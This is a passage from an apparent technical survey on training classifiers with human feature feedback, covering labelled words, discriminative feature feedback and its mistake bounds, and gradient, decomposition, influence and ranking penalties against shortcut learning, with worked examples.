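Words that nobody labelled also gain weight. If "goal" often occurs with the labelled word "puck", raising the weight of "goal" helps to meet the target, and the penalty on squared weights favours spreading the weight across both words. Druck and colleagues intended this, and it usually improves results. When they barred the model from using unlabelled words, the F-score fell from 70 to 64 on messages from 20 newsgroups and from 80 to 77 on film reviews.

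The same mechanism also strengthens shortcuts. Suppose an annotator labels "excellent" as positive and "dreadful" as negative, and the unlabelled texts are the two reviews from the earlier example. "Subtitled" occurs exactly where "excellent" does, so training gives the two words equal weights, and the "excellent sequel" falls on the decision boundary again. If the classifier could not use unlabelled words, it would learn the sentiment rule.

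### How much time labelled words save

Three people each labelled 100 words and then 100 documents for three two-way tasks, such as telling messages about IBM computers from messages about Macs. They labelled words 3.7 times faster than documents on average, and the classifiers trained on word labels were one percentage point more accurate at the end. On the IBM and Mac task, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, whereas ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%. This order favoured the documents, because the annotators already knew the task when they reached them.

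Sentiment has fewer obvious keywords than these tasks. For film reviews, the team automatically drew up 50 candidate words by clustering the unlabelled text. A simulated annotator who knew the true labels accepted fewer than five of them on average, and the F-score was only 62, which about 20 labelled reviews would match. The figure of 80 came from candidates the team had picked using the true labels, which a real project wouldn't have. So the saving depends heavily on somebody thinking of the right words.

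In *Active Learning by Labeling Features* (2009), Druck, Settles and McCallum had the program choose which words to ask about, and the user could skip any of them. The program picked words that were fairly common and occurred where its predictions were uncertain. The tasks were to divide apartment advertisements into fields such as rent and contact details, and bibliographic references into fields such as author and title. Based on timings of real users, the simulations counted 4 seconds for labelling a feature, 2 for skipping one and 0.7 for labelling one word in a text. After ten simulated minutes, the program labelled 74.6% of the words in the advertisements and 88.1% of those in the references correctly, compared with 57.9% and 83.2% for the best method that used labelled texts. Three real users also got better results by labelling features.

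*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) combines both kinds of question in one program, DUALIST, which retrains quickly enough to use interactively.

### How many labels a named feature can save

Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, analysed two ways of using words that annotators name as predictive. The first reduces the penalty on the squared weights of those words. This is equivalent to multiplying the words' feature values, so Raghavan and colleagues' factor of 10 corresponds to a penalty one hundredth as large.

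Statistical learning theory puts an upper limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. If the penalty on named words is 1/c of the normal one, the main term in this limit is proportional to

√((R + U/c) / n)

where n is the number of training texts, R is the sum of the squared values of the relevant words in a text, and U is the same sum for all the other words. (The limit uses the text for which R + U/c is largest.) Take texts of 100 different words, each with the value 1, of which five are relevant. Without feedback c is 1, and R + U/c is 100. With c = 20 it is 5 + 95/20, or 9.75, so about a tenth as many training texts make the term equally small.

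This reduces an upper limit, so the number of labels a classifier actually needs may fall by less. It also assumes that the annotators have named every word the ideal classifier uses.

The second analysis allows a marked word to stand for related ones. An annotator who marks "filibuster" in a political article has picked a rare word, but the article's other words about parliament are probably good evidence too. Poulis and Dasgupta therefore describe each document as a mixture of topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. Only some topics predict a label. The annotator labels a document and marks a word or two, and the program adds one to that label's count in each topic the words belong to. Once a topic has enough counts and a large enough share are for one label, the program assigns the topic that label.

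If the predictive topics are equally common, the number of documents an annotator must go through is at most proportional to

P × ln(T × L)

where P is the number of predictive topics, T the number of all topics and L the number of labels. Irrelevant topics cost very little. With 20 labels, going from 200 topics to 2,000 without adding predictive ones raises the logarithm only from 8.3 to 10.6.

Poulis and Dasgupta also prove that without the marked words, it is NP-complete even to find an assignment of labels to topics that could have produced the data, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This result concerns computing time and does not show that labels alone would require more documents.

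In their experiments with simulated feedback on six text collections, marked words helped most when labels were scarce, and the benefit shrank as more labels were added. That fits the table from Raghavan and colleagues.

### Naming the difference between two examples

A word like "filibuster" predicts a class, whereas stripes, which many animals have, only help to tell a zebra from a horse. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), turned comparisons of this kind into a protocol between a learner, which is a program, and a human teacher. Each round has four steps:

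1. A new input arrives.
2. The learner predicts its label and points to an earlier input with that label as the reason.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher does nothing.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that the new input has and the earlier one lacks, or the reverse.

The learner keeps a list of rules. Each rule belongs to one earlier input and consists of a label and a set of conditions. A new input gets the label of the first rule whose conditions it meets, or a default label if it meets none. When a rule gives the wrong label, the learner adds the teacher's feature to that rule as a condition that excludes the new input. When the default label is wrong, the learner starts a new rule with the teacher's feature as its only condition.

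Dasgupta and colleagues ran the method on a data set of 101 animals in seven classes, and four of them are enough to work through it by hand. The first is a frog, so "amphibian" becomes the default class.

| Animal | Learner's answer | Teacher's correction | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herring | Amphibian, like the frog | Fish: it has no legs | No legs → fish |
| Sea snake | Fish, like the herring | Reptile: it has no fins | No legs and fins → fish |
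| Sea snake again | Amphibian, like the frog | Reptile: it has a tail | Tail → reptile |
| Newt | Reptile, like the sea snake | Amphibian: it has legs | Tail and no legs → reptile |

After these four mistakes, the learner classifies all four animals correctly. The last mistake was avoidable. "It has a tail" is a true difference between a sea snake and a frog, but newts have tails too. If the teacher had said "it has no legs", the newt would have matched no rule, and the learner would have correctly classified it as an amphibian by default. In the full run, in which the learner made 14 mistakes, a program played the teacher and picked at random among the features that separated the two animals. Dasgupta and colleagues expect that a person would choose better.

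A classifier built this way relies only on features that a teacher has named. Its explanations are faithful in one respect, because the earlier animal it points to is either the one whose rule it applied or the default animal. However, a reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the method, objected that it seems to shift the entire effort of building the model to the user. That objection is largely fair, since the teacher supplied every condition in the final list.

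### Why the number of mistakes has a limit

The guarantee assumes that the inputs fall into m groups, which the learner doesn't know. All members of a group have the same label, and for any two groups with different labels there is a single feature that every member of one has and every member of the other lacks. The teacher must always name such a feature. Under these conditions the learner makes at most m² mistakes, however many inputs it sees. The proof is short:

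- Every condition in a rule holds for the whole group of the input that the rule belongs to, because the teacher's features apply to whole groups.
- The learner starts a new rule only for an input that matches no existing rule. That input must come from a group without a rule, so there are never more than m rules.
- A rule starts with one condition. Each later condition excludes at least one further group with a different label, so a rule never has more than m conditions.
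- Each mistake adds exactly one condition, and m rules with m conditions each have m² conditions in total.

This argument doesn't depend on how many features are available, so there can be infinitely many. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit is k × m.

Any labelling that follows a decision tree with m leaves meets the assumptions, because the paths to any two leaves split at some question, and that question is a feature that separates them. The assumptions also fit any labelling where every two inputs differ in some feature, because each input can be its own group. But then m is the number of inputs, and the limit is useless. The guarantee is useful only when a few broad groups cover the data.

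### Teachers who make mistakes

Penguins and platypuses fit simple groups badly, and teachers make errors. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, first show that giving each exception its own group can greatly increase the total number of groups. Suppose that every input is positive except the one that has none of the d available features. To separate the positive inputs from this exception, each positive group needs a feature that all its members share. Inputs with only one feature each therefore need d different groups, so a single exception turns one group into d + 1. They also prove that with m groups, any algorithm makes at least on the order of m² mistakes in the worst case, so the extra groups would lead to many more mistakes.

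Their own algorithm is more cautious. It adds a condition to a rule only after the teacher has given the same feature for that rule more often than exceptions could explain, and it deletes rules that look as if an exception started them. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that a smaller change works better. It keeps the 2018 method almost as it was but deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, since a rule free of exceptions needs at most m − 1. With k exceptions, the limit is

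m × (m − 1) + m × k

For 10 groups and 5 exceptions, this allows 140 mistakes, while the 2020 limit allows up to 915 if the exceptions can all involve the same feature. Each exception can still cause up to m mistakes. Sabato could reduce this to a constant, six on average, only when every group has a different label, because the correct label then identifies the rule that needs repair.

All these results depend on the assumption about groups. Bar Oz and colleagues drop it and allow any class of teachers. A teacher consists of a labelling of the inputs and a choice of feature for every pair of inputs with different labels. They define the dimension d of such a class as the largest number of mistakes that can be forced on a learner, whatever it answers, while all the feedback still fits some teacher in the class. In this error-free case, called the realizable setting, they prove that the best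 deterministic learner makes exactly d mistakes in the worst case.

One of their examples shows how much naming a feature can help. Each input is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and its label is the digit at one fixed position that the learner doesn't know. With labels alone, an adversary can cause mistakes forever, because infinitely many positions always remain possible. With feature feedback, the dimension is 1. The learner answers 0 and points to the all-zero sequence until it is wrong. The teacher then names the position that determines the label, where the two sequences differ.

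Suppose up to k rounds contain wrong feedback. A simple strategy is to run the best learner for error-free feedback and restart it whenever it makes more than d mistakes, since that can happen only if some feedback was wrong. This strategy makes at most (k + 1) × d + k mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that for some classes of teachers no learner can do much better, so each wrong round can add about d mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, by contrast, the best limit is k plus a term of the order of √(k × d) + d, so when there are many errors, each adds little more than one mistake.

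This happens because a wrong label can spoil later explanations. In the constructed class, secret sharing splits the correct rule into pieces. This is a cryptographic technique in which d pieces are enough to recover a secret, but d − 1 give no information about it. Each mistake gives the learner one piece, and pieces combine only if the learner pointed to the same earlier example every time. If that example had a wrong label, its pieces are useless, but the learner cannot discover this until it has made d mistakes while pointing to it.

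The dimension d therefore determines the number of mistakes in the error-free case but not in the noisy one. Any problem of learning from labels can be given a teacher whose feature is always "it is this particular input", which tells the learner nothing new. This leaves d unchanged, and each error adds as few mistakes as it did with labels alone. Two problems can thus have the same d while a wrong round adds about one mistake in the first and about d in the second. Which property of a problem determines this number is an open question.

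### Where annotators depart from the assumptions

Poulis and Dasgupta's topic method tolerates annotators' errors if they are not systematic. No wrong label may occur too often when an annotator selects a topic, and annotators must not consistently avoid an informative topic. Poulis and Dasgupta's small study with five annotators broke the first condition. In four of five newsgroups, the words the annotators chose were better predictors than the words they passed over. In the newsgroup for items on sale, the chosen words were worse, because some annotators had confused its messages with those about cars and computer graphics. On average, 63% of the documents containing a chosen word belonged to that newsgroup, against 76% for the words passed over. Druck and colleagues' method would have assumed 90% for the same chosen words.

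The limit based on lighter penalties requires annotators to identify every relevant word, but Raghavan and colleagues' participants missed about a third of the important ones. One participant passed over "ct" in financial news because she did not realise it stood for cents until she read the documents. Raghavan and colleagues' design asks about words and documents together, which gives people a chance to notice words they would otherwise miss.

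In the comparison protocol, the teacher sees two animals but must name a feature that separates two groups whose boundaries nobody has written down. People can easily name a feature that distinguishes the two animals but not their groups, as with the sea snake's tail. Dasgupta and Sabato count such answers as exceptions, so the guarantee holds only if they are rare. They also require the teacher to name the same feature every time the same two groups come up. The learner must also be able to check the named feature on new inputs, which is easy for a word but requires a reliable detector for stripes.

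Even a teacher who meets every condition can teach a shortcut. Suppose a learner calls the review of the excellent subtitled film negative and points to the review of the dreadful sequel, and the teacher gives "it is subtitled" as the difference. If all the good films in the collection are subtitled and none of the bad ones are, this feature separates the two groups perfectly, and the limit on mistakes holds. But the learner will get a later review of an excellent sequel without subtitles wrong, and only a teacher who is still checking its answers can correct the rule.

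## Penalties on the gradient of unmarked features

In a linear classifier, feedback about "subtitled" can act on that word's weight. A neural network may have millions of weights, none of which applies only to "subtitled", so training has to control the word's effect in some other way. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each input feature changes. Their training loss includes a penalty on the squared gradient of every feature that a person has marked as irrelevant.

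### The gradient as an attribution

For a linear score w·x, the input gradient is the list of weights w. For a network, the gradient differs from one input to the next and describes only the effect of small changes. Computing it takes about as long as one prediction. Ross and colleagues compared it with LIME, a method that repeatedly hides parts of an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. On newsgroup messages, the two methods gave similar weights to the same words, but LIME took 2.59 seconds per explanation and the gradient took 0.0005 seconds. Speed matters because training recomputes the attribution of every annotated example on every pass through the data.

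A feature can be important even if its gradient is small. If a network is already certain of its answer, slightly changing the word that made it certain may have almost no effect. Because of this, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, so Ross and colleagues shrink only the gradients of irrelevant features. Their masks therefore mark the irrelevant features, and a developer whose highlights mark the relevant ones must invert those highlights.

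### The loss, term by term

Training minimises

−(sum of log p_correct) + λ₁ × (sum of (A × G)²) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

The first term is the ordinary loss, where p_correct is the probability the model gives to the correct class for each training example. The middle term is a sum over every feature of every example. A is 1 if someone has marked the feature as irrelevant in that example and 0 otherwise. G is the derivative of the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes with respect to that feature. The last term is the usual penalty on large weights.

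Suppose there are two classes and a logistic function turns the model's score into the probability p. Then G equals the gradient of the score times (1 − 2p). At p = 0.95 this factor is −0.9, so the penalty acts on nearly the whole gradient of the score. The gradient of the probability itself would have the factor p × (1 − p), which is only 0.0475 at p = 0.95, and a model could reduce a penalty on that gradient just by becoming more confident. Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice.

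If A is 0 throughout for unannotated examples, their loss is the ordinary one, so they can go into the same training run as annotated examples. If A is 1 throughout, the penalty makes the model less sensitive to all its inputs, which can itself improve accuracy on new data. A gain from human masks may therefore have little to do with which features people chose, as with contrast examples.

The middle term makes training slower and increases memory use. To adjust the weights, the training algorithm needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, and this loss already contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, so the algorithm has to compute second derivatives. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) reported that on a small digit-recognition task, one pass through the data took 11.2 seconds instead of 4.7, and peak memory rose from 0.027 to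 0.046 gigabytes.

Developers usually choose a penalty's strength by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out data. That doesn't work here if the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size, which meant λ₁ = 1,000 in most of their experiments. Changing λ₁ by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger value the penalty outweighed the labels and the model did no better than random guessing.

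### The penalty in a linear model

In the two-review example, suppose the highlights are "excellent" and "dreadful", so the masks mark "subtitled" in the positive review and "sequel" in the negative one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the penalty apply to the gradient of the score itself, and require scores of exactly +1 and −1. If "subtitled" has the weight u, "excellent" must have 1 − u, and the positive review contributes

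(1 − u)² + u² + λu²

to the total. This is smallest when u = 1/(2 + λ). The negative review gives the same sizes with the signs reversed.

| λ | excellent | subtitled | dreadful | sequel | Score of an "excellent sequel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The shortcut keeps a little weight however large λ is. In a linear model, the method amounts to a heavier weight penalty on unmarked words. Multiplying the values of marked words by 10, as Raghavan and colleagues do, has the same effect as setting λ to 99. Unlike a contrast example, the penalty directly shrinks the weight of every unmarked word, including any that the annotator merely overlooked.

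With λ = 8, the gradient for "subtitled" is 0.1 in every possible review, and the model's reliance on the word is also 0.1 wherever it occurs. Training therefore cannot improve the explanation without also changing what the score depends on. With a neural network it can, because the penalty acts only near the training inputs, where the gradient can vanish even though the network still relies on the word.

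### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the method by training small networks on data with shortcuts whose location they knew. In the best-known test, they added a grey patch to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without patches, the network classified 96% of test images correctly. With them, it reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When they trained it with masks over the patches, test accuracy returned to its level without patches.

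A second test combined two unrelated data sets, so that each of 100 examples had four measurements of an iris flower and 30 of a breast tumour. A network trained on both sets of measurements had an average accuracy of 92%, which fell to 81% when the team removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty on the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

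Both tests alter the shortcut and check the predictions, so they measure how much the model relies on it, not just how the explanations look. Ross later concluded that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions", which is a fair reading of these results. But the conditions were favourable, because each shortcut had its own pixels or columns and the masks covered it completely.

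The number of masks needed depended on how training used them. In images of 25 pixels, two rules separated the classes equally well: the four corners had the same colour, or the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Without masks, the network always learned the corner rule. Masks over the corners made it switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included annotated images, 50 were enough.

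On the same images, marking every pixel except the corners as irrelevant let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy when examples were few. Ross and colleagues suspect that the top-row rule is harder to learn, because three different colours can appear in 24 arrangements, while four matching corners can appear in only four.

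### Finding other rules without annotation

When nobody knows which features are shortcuts, Ross and colleagues let the model's own gradients supply the masks:

1. Train a network without a penalty.
2. In each training example, mark the features whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the masks and repeat, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

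This produces a series of classifiers that may use different rules, and an expert then chooses among them. On the tiny colour images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than chance because no other rule was left. On the digits with patches, the second network matched the accuracy achieved without patches, but the last networks used the patches again in some cases. On newsgroup messages, test accuracy was unstable between rounds.

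The procedure can also fail completely, and Ross acknowledges that one can construct such cases. In the two-review example, the first classifier gives all four words weights of the same size, so step 2 marks all four. The next penalty falls on them equally, and training produces the same rule again.

### Penalising contextual decomposition scores

A gradient treats each pixel separately, whereas a patch or an object is a group of pixels. Rieger and colleagues therefore replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which scores a chosen group of features as a whole. The method splits each layer's output into the part that comes from the group and the part that comes from everything else. The group's part of the final output is its score. Training adds to the loss the absolute difference between this score and a target that a person supplies, which is 0 for an irrelevant group.

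In a linear model, this score, too, matches the deletion test exactly. In a network, the method calculates the scores while computing the prediction, so training needs no second derivatives. On the small digit task, it was still slower than the gradient penalty and used more memory, taking 17.1 seconds per pass. Rieger and colleagues expect savings mainly when developers retrain only the last layers of a large network.

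Their main test used photographs of skin lesions, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign photographs, but none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured patch on the skin. A program found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to draw masks. The results below are AUC values. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random malignant image a higher cancer score than a random benign one.

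| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, after discarding images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The decomposition penalty did best, but it beat discarding the images with patches by only 0.01. No malignant image in the test set had a patch, so these figures don't show whether the classifier would overlook a cancer next to a patch. The gradient penalty's poor result is weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced the team to use small batches and a low learning rate and to try few settings.

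The lesion data also contained a shortcut that nobody had marked. By a rough count, rulers or similar measures appeared in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, and the networks learned to use them whether or not they were trained with the penalty on patches.

Scoring groups of features also allows feedback that a mask cannot express. In another experiment, each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the colours were inverted in the test images. Ordinary training and the gradient penalty both gave 0.2% accuracy. When Rieger and colleagues penalised the scores of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, accuracy rose to 31%, compared with 10% for guessing.

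### Penalising influence

An input gradient describes how a trained model's output changes with its input, while an influence function describes how the model would have differed if a training example had been slightly different. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought influence functions from statistics to machine learning and notes that they require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

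Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, leave out the part that takes the most computation, a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. What remains measures how strongly each feature of a training example affects the update to the weights. They multiply this by the input gradient and penalise the square of the product for features marked as irrelevant. Their masks may also contain −1 for features that should matter, but squaring removes the sign in the published formula, so −1 has the same effect as 1.

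On the digits with patches, training needed fewer passes than with the gradient penalty but took nine minutes instead of seven. Two tests on real photographs are more informative. In the first, a classifier told horses from dogs partly by a source tag in the corner of the picture. In the second, a classifier identified diseased leaf samples partly by the background. Shao and colleagues scrambled either the region marked as irrelevant or the rest of the image, then measured accuracy, where chance is about 50%.

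| Training | Horses and dogs: irrelevant region scrambled | Horses and dogs: rest scrambled | Leaves: irrelevant region scrambled | Leaves: rest scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 71 | 74 | 50 | 70 |
| Gradient penalty | 81 | 65 | 54 | 54 |
| Influence penalty | 84 | 76 | 62 | 51 |

A classifier that uses the right evidence should do well when the irrelevant region is scrambled and badly when everything else is scrambled. On the leaves, the influence penalty comes closest to this. On horses and dogs, accuracy with this penalty is still 76% when only the irrelevant region is intact, slightly higher than with no feedback. With the gradient penalty, it is 65%, so the gradient penalty seems to reduce reliance on the tag more, although Shao and colleagues present the experiment as a success for influence functions.

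### Stronger penalties and masks made by other models

In a large network the gradient can change sharply between nearly identical inputs, so its value at a training example doesn't reliably indicate its values nearby. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient that occurs when the irrelevant features vary within a set distance of the example. If this maximum is small, no change of that size can alter the output much. Finding it exactly is too slow for real networks, so they approximate it by random sampling, by a directed search or by calculating an upper limit. They report that their method made 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, and that masks on 20% of the training examples were enough to remove a shortcut.

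Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, kept the 2017 loss and automated the creation of the masks. An expert writes one description of each class's identifying features, such as the signs of a diseased knee in an X-ray. For the training images on which the classifier is most confident, a program groups the pixels with high attributions into regions. GPT-4o, which handles both images and text, compares each region with the description and labels it relevant or irrelevant. The irrelevant regions, such as a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray, become the mask. Koebler and colleagues report less dependence on shortcuts in both artificial and real data. The procedure can mask only regions with high attributions, so a shortcut that the attributions miss will stay in the model.

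In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) applied the idea to vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate. Their method uses relevance maps instead of gradients. These maps trace the output score back through the layers and divide it among the squares. A language model lists typical parts of each class, such as a bird's long beak, and an image model marks them in the pictures. Training then raises the relevance of the marked parts and lowers it everywhere else. Another loss term keeps the network's predictions close to its original ones, because without it the maps came to match the marked parts but accuracy fell.

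This retraining used only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the average gain in percentage points across four networks. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Classes used in retraining | Other classes |
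|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-A | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| ObjectNet | +6.1 | +6.5 |

These gains are in out-of-domain accuracy, and they extend to classes for which the network saw no masks. Using parts rather than whole objects contributed less than the paper's title suggests. In a separate comparison on ImageNet-A, masks of whole objects produced a gain of about eight points, compared with ten for masks of parts. Lowering relevance outside the parts also mattered more on ImageNet-A than raising it inside them. One network lost five points there when it was trained without the lowering. Training it without the raising made no difference on ImageNet-A, but lost two points on drawings and other artistic images. On ImageNet-A, at least, this supports Ross and colleagues' choice to penalise only the irrelevant features.

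### Separate masks for each diagnosis

A chest X-ray may show several abnormalities at once, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) avoided this problem by penalising the explanations of classifiers that each made a single yes-or-no decision. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained one network to recognise 14 abnormalities, with a separate explanation and mask for each.

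The explanations come from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in a late layer of the network and adds them up into a heatmap for one class. Faruqui and Dubey keep the parts of the heatmap with at least half of its maximum intensity. The penalty is the share of the remaining heat that falls outside the boxes radiologists drew for that abnormality. If 5 of 20 units of heat fall outside, the penalty is 0.25. The penalty doesn't require the heat to fill a box, because boxes also contain healthy tissue.

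The table compares training without the penalty and with it at full strength.

| Network | Share of heat inside the boxes | F-score for the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The diagnoses changed very little despite large changes in the heatmaps. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so the small changes in the F-score may be due to chance. They used Grad-CAM for both training and evaluation, and they acknowledge that better agreement with the boxes does not establish that the heatmaps are faithful. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the F-scores don't show whether the networks had stopped relying on a shortcut.

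Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, measured the effect of human input separately. Their network produces a map for each of four diseases. One penalty compares the maps with expert masks, and another, which needs no human input, discourages similarity between maps of different diseases. The AUC was 88.1% with neither penalty, 88.4% with the mask penalty alone, and 89.3% with the second penalty, with or without the masks. Adding the masks to the second penalty raised the F-score from 67.6% to 69.4%, but the standard deviation across five runs was between one and two points.

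## Ranking losses and the test with random highlights

Ross and colleagues penalised only the gradients of irrelevant features because zero is the only target that can be set in advance. For relevant features, a person can often say which of two matters more, but not how large either gradient should be. Human importance scores may run from 0 to 1, while a network's gradients have no fixed range, so a ranking loss compares their order instead of their size. It penalises the model when it ranks the importance of two features differently from the person.

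### Ranked words in a support vector machine

Small, Wallace and colleagues (2011), in *The Constrained Weight Space SVM*, applied the idea to words. In their film-review example, an expert ranks "terrific" above "lively", "lively" above "muddy" and "muddy" above "terrible". Each pair of neighbours in the ranking adds a constraint to the support vector machine:

weight of higher word − weight of lower word ≥ ρ

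Training then minimises

½ × (sum of squared weights) + C₁ × (sum of shortfalls) − C₂ × (sum of ρ)

The expert supplies only the order, and training sets the gap ρ for each pair. The minus sign favors wide gaps, so training doesn't produce weights like 0.51 and 0.49 that barely satisfy the ranking. A cap keeps the ranked words' weights within twice the range of an ordinary support vector machine's weights.

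In the two-review example, suppose a person ranks "excellent" above "subtitled" and "sequel" above "dreadful". If training has to fit both labels, "excellent" gets a weight of 0.5 + C₂ and "subtitled" a weight of 0.5 − C₂. With C₂ = 0.3, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as with contrast examples and a margin of 0.8. With C₂ = 0.5, training returns the sentiment rule. A larger C₂ would make "subtitled" count against a film, but the cap of 1 prevents this.

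Small and colleagues wanted to help doctors find the relevant abstracts among the thousands that a medical literature search returns. Doctors were reluctant to highlight every abstract, but they could rank words in one sitting. For one review, a clinician sorted 70 words that suggest relevance into six ranks and 11 that suggest irrelevance into three. On this review and a second one, training with ranked words worked better than both an ordinary support vector machine and Druck and colleagues' method of training with labelled words, especially when few relevant abstracts had labels.

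Ranking words also worked better than using contrast examples on Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews, but the comparison was uneven. The contrast examples came from a person's highlights, while Small and colleagues used the reviews' true labels to compute which words to rank and in what order.

### Answering questions about images

Later work on ranking losses mostly concerns visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question about it and picks an answer from a fixed list. The model can often take a shortcut by guessing the answer from the question alone. For example, it can answer "What color are the bananas?" with "yellow" and usually be right.

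Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built a benchmark called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", to expose this shortcut. They grouped the questions in an existing collection by their opening words and their answer, then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. Every model they tried did much worse on VQA-CP than on the original collection. The accuracy of the winner of a 2016 competition, for example, fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

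Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make models use the image by ranking its regions. Their human data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred image and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. These attention maps covered about 6% of the collection. The model they trained first detects objects and other regions in an image and describes each with a list of numbers. A region's human importance is

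average attention inside / (average attention inside + average attention outside)

The model's own importance score is its sensitivity to the region:

S(a, v) = sum over i of ∂(score of answer a) / ∂vᵢ

Here v is the list of numbers that describes the region, and a is the correct answer. Selvaraju and colleagues use the correct answer even when the model predicts a different one, because it is unclear what evidence should support a wrong answer.

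HINT, short for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, compares every pair of regions and minimises

(sum over misordered pairs of the gap between their sensitivities) + λ × (ordinary loss)

Suppose three regions have human scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and sensitivities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Pair | Human order | Model's order | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 > 0.5 | 0.2 < 0.6 | 0.4 |
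| 1 and 3 | 0.8 > 0.1 | 0.2 < 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 > 0.1 | 0.6 > 0.3 | 0 |

The ranking loss is 0.5. Training can reduce it by raising the sensitivity to region 1 or lowering the other two. But dividing all three sensitivities by ten also reduces it, to 0.05, without changing their order, and a model that ignores the image has a ranking loss of zero. Only the ordinary loss discourages shrinking all the sensitivities. Sensitivities of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39 also give a ranking loss of zero, even though such a model is almost as sensitive to the irrelevant region as to the relevant one.

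HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP and from 62.9% to 63.4% on the original collection. On new images, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human attention rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still weak.

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the ranking loss to the model's attention weights, which set how much each region contributes to a summary of the image. Accuracy on VQA-CP did not improve. They argue that later layers can ignore the summary, so a model can learn human-like attention without using what it attends to. When they hid regions one at a time, the changes in the model's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

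### Self-critical reasoning

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can be sensitive to the right region and still give the wrong answer. Their baseline model answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, when asked what a man is eating, even though the region that most influenced this answer showed a banana. HINT uses only the correct answer's sensitivities, so it does not address the wrong answer's reliance on the banana.

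Their method has two losses. The first needs only a set of regions that probably matters, with no ranking inside it. For each region in the set, training adds up the amounts by which regions outside the set exceed it in sensitivity, and the loss is the smallest of these totals:

min over v in the set of [sum over u outside the set of max(S(correct, u) − S(correct, v), 0)]

In the three-region case, suppose regions 1 and 2 are in the set. Region 2 has a higher sensitivity than region 3, so the loss is already zero, whereas HINT would still push region 1's sensitivity above region 2's. The looser requirement is sensible because attention maps often also highlight the important object's neighbours.

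The second loss uses the region that gave the smallest total, called v*. It covers up to five wrong answers that the model scores above the correct one:

sum over wrong answers a of d(a) × [S(a, v*) − S(correct, v*)]

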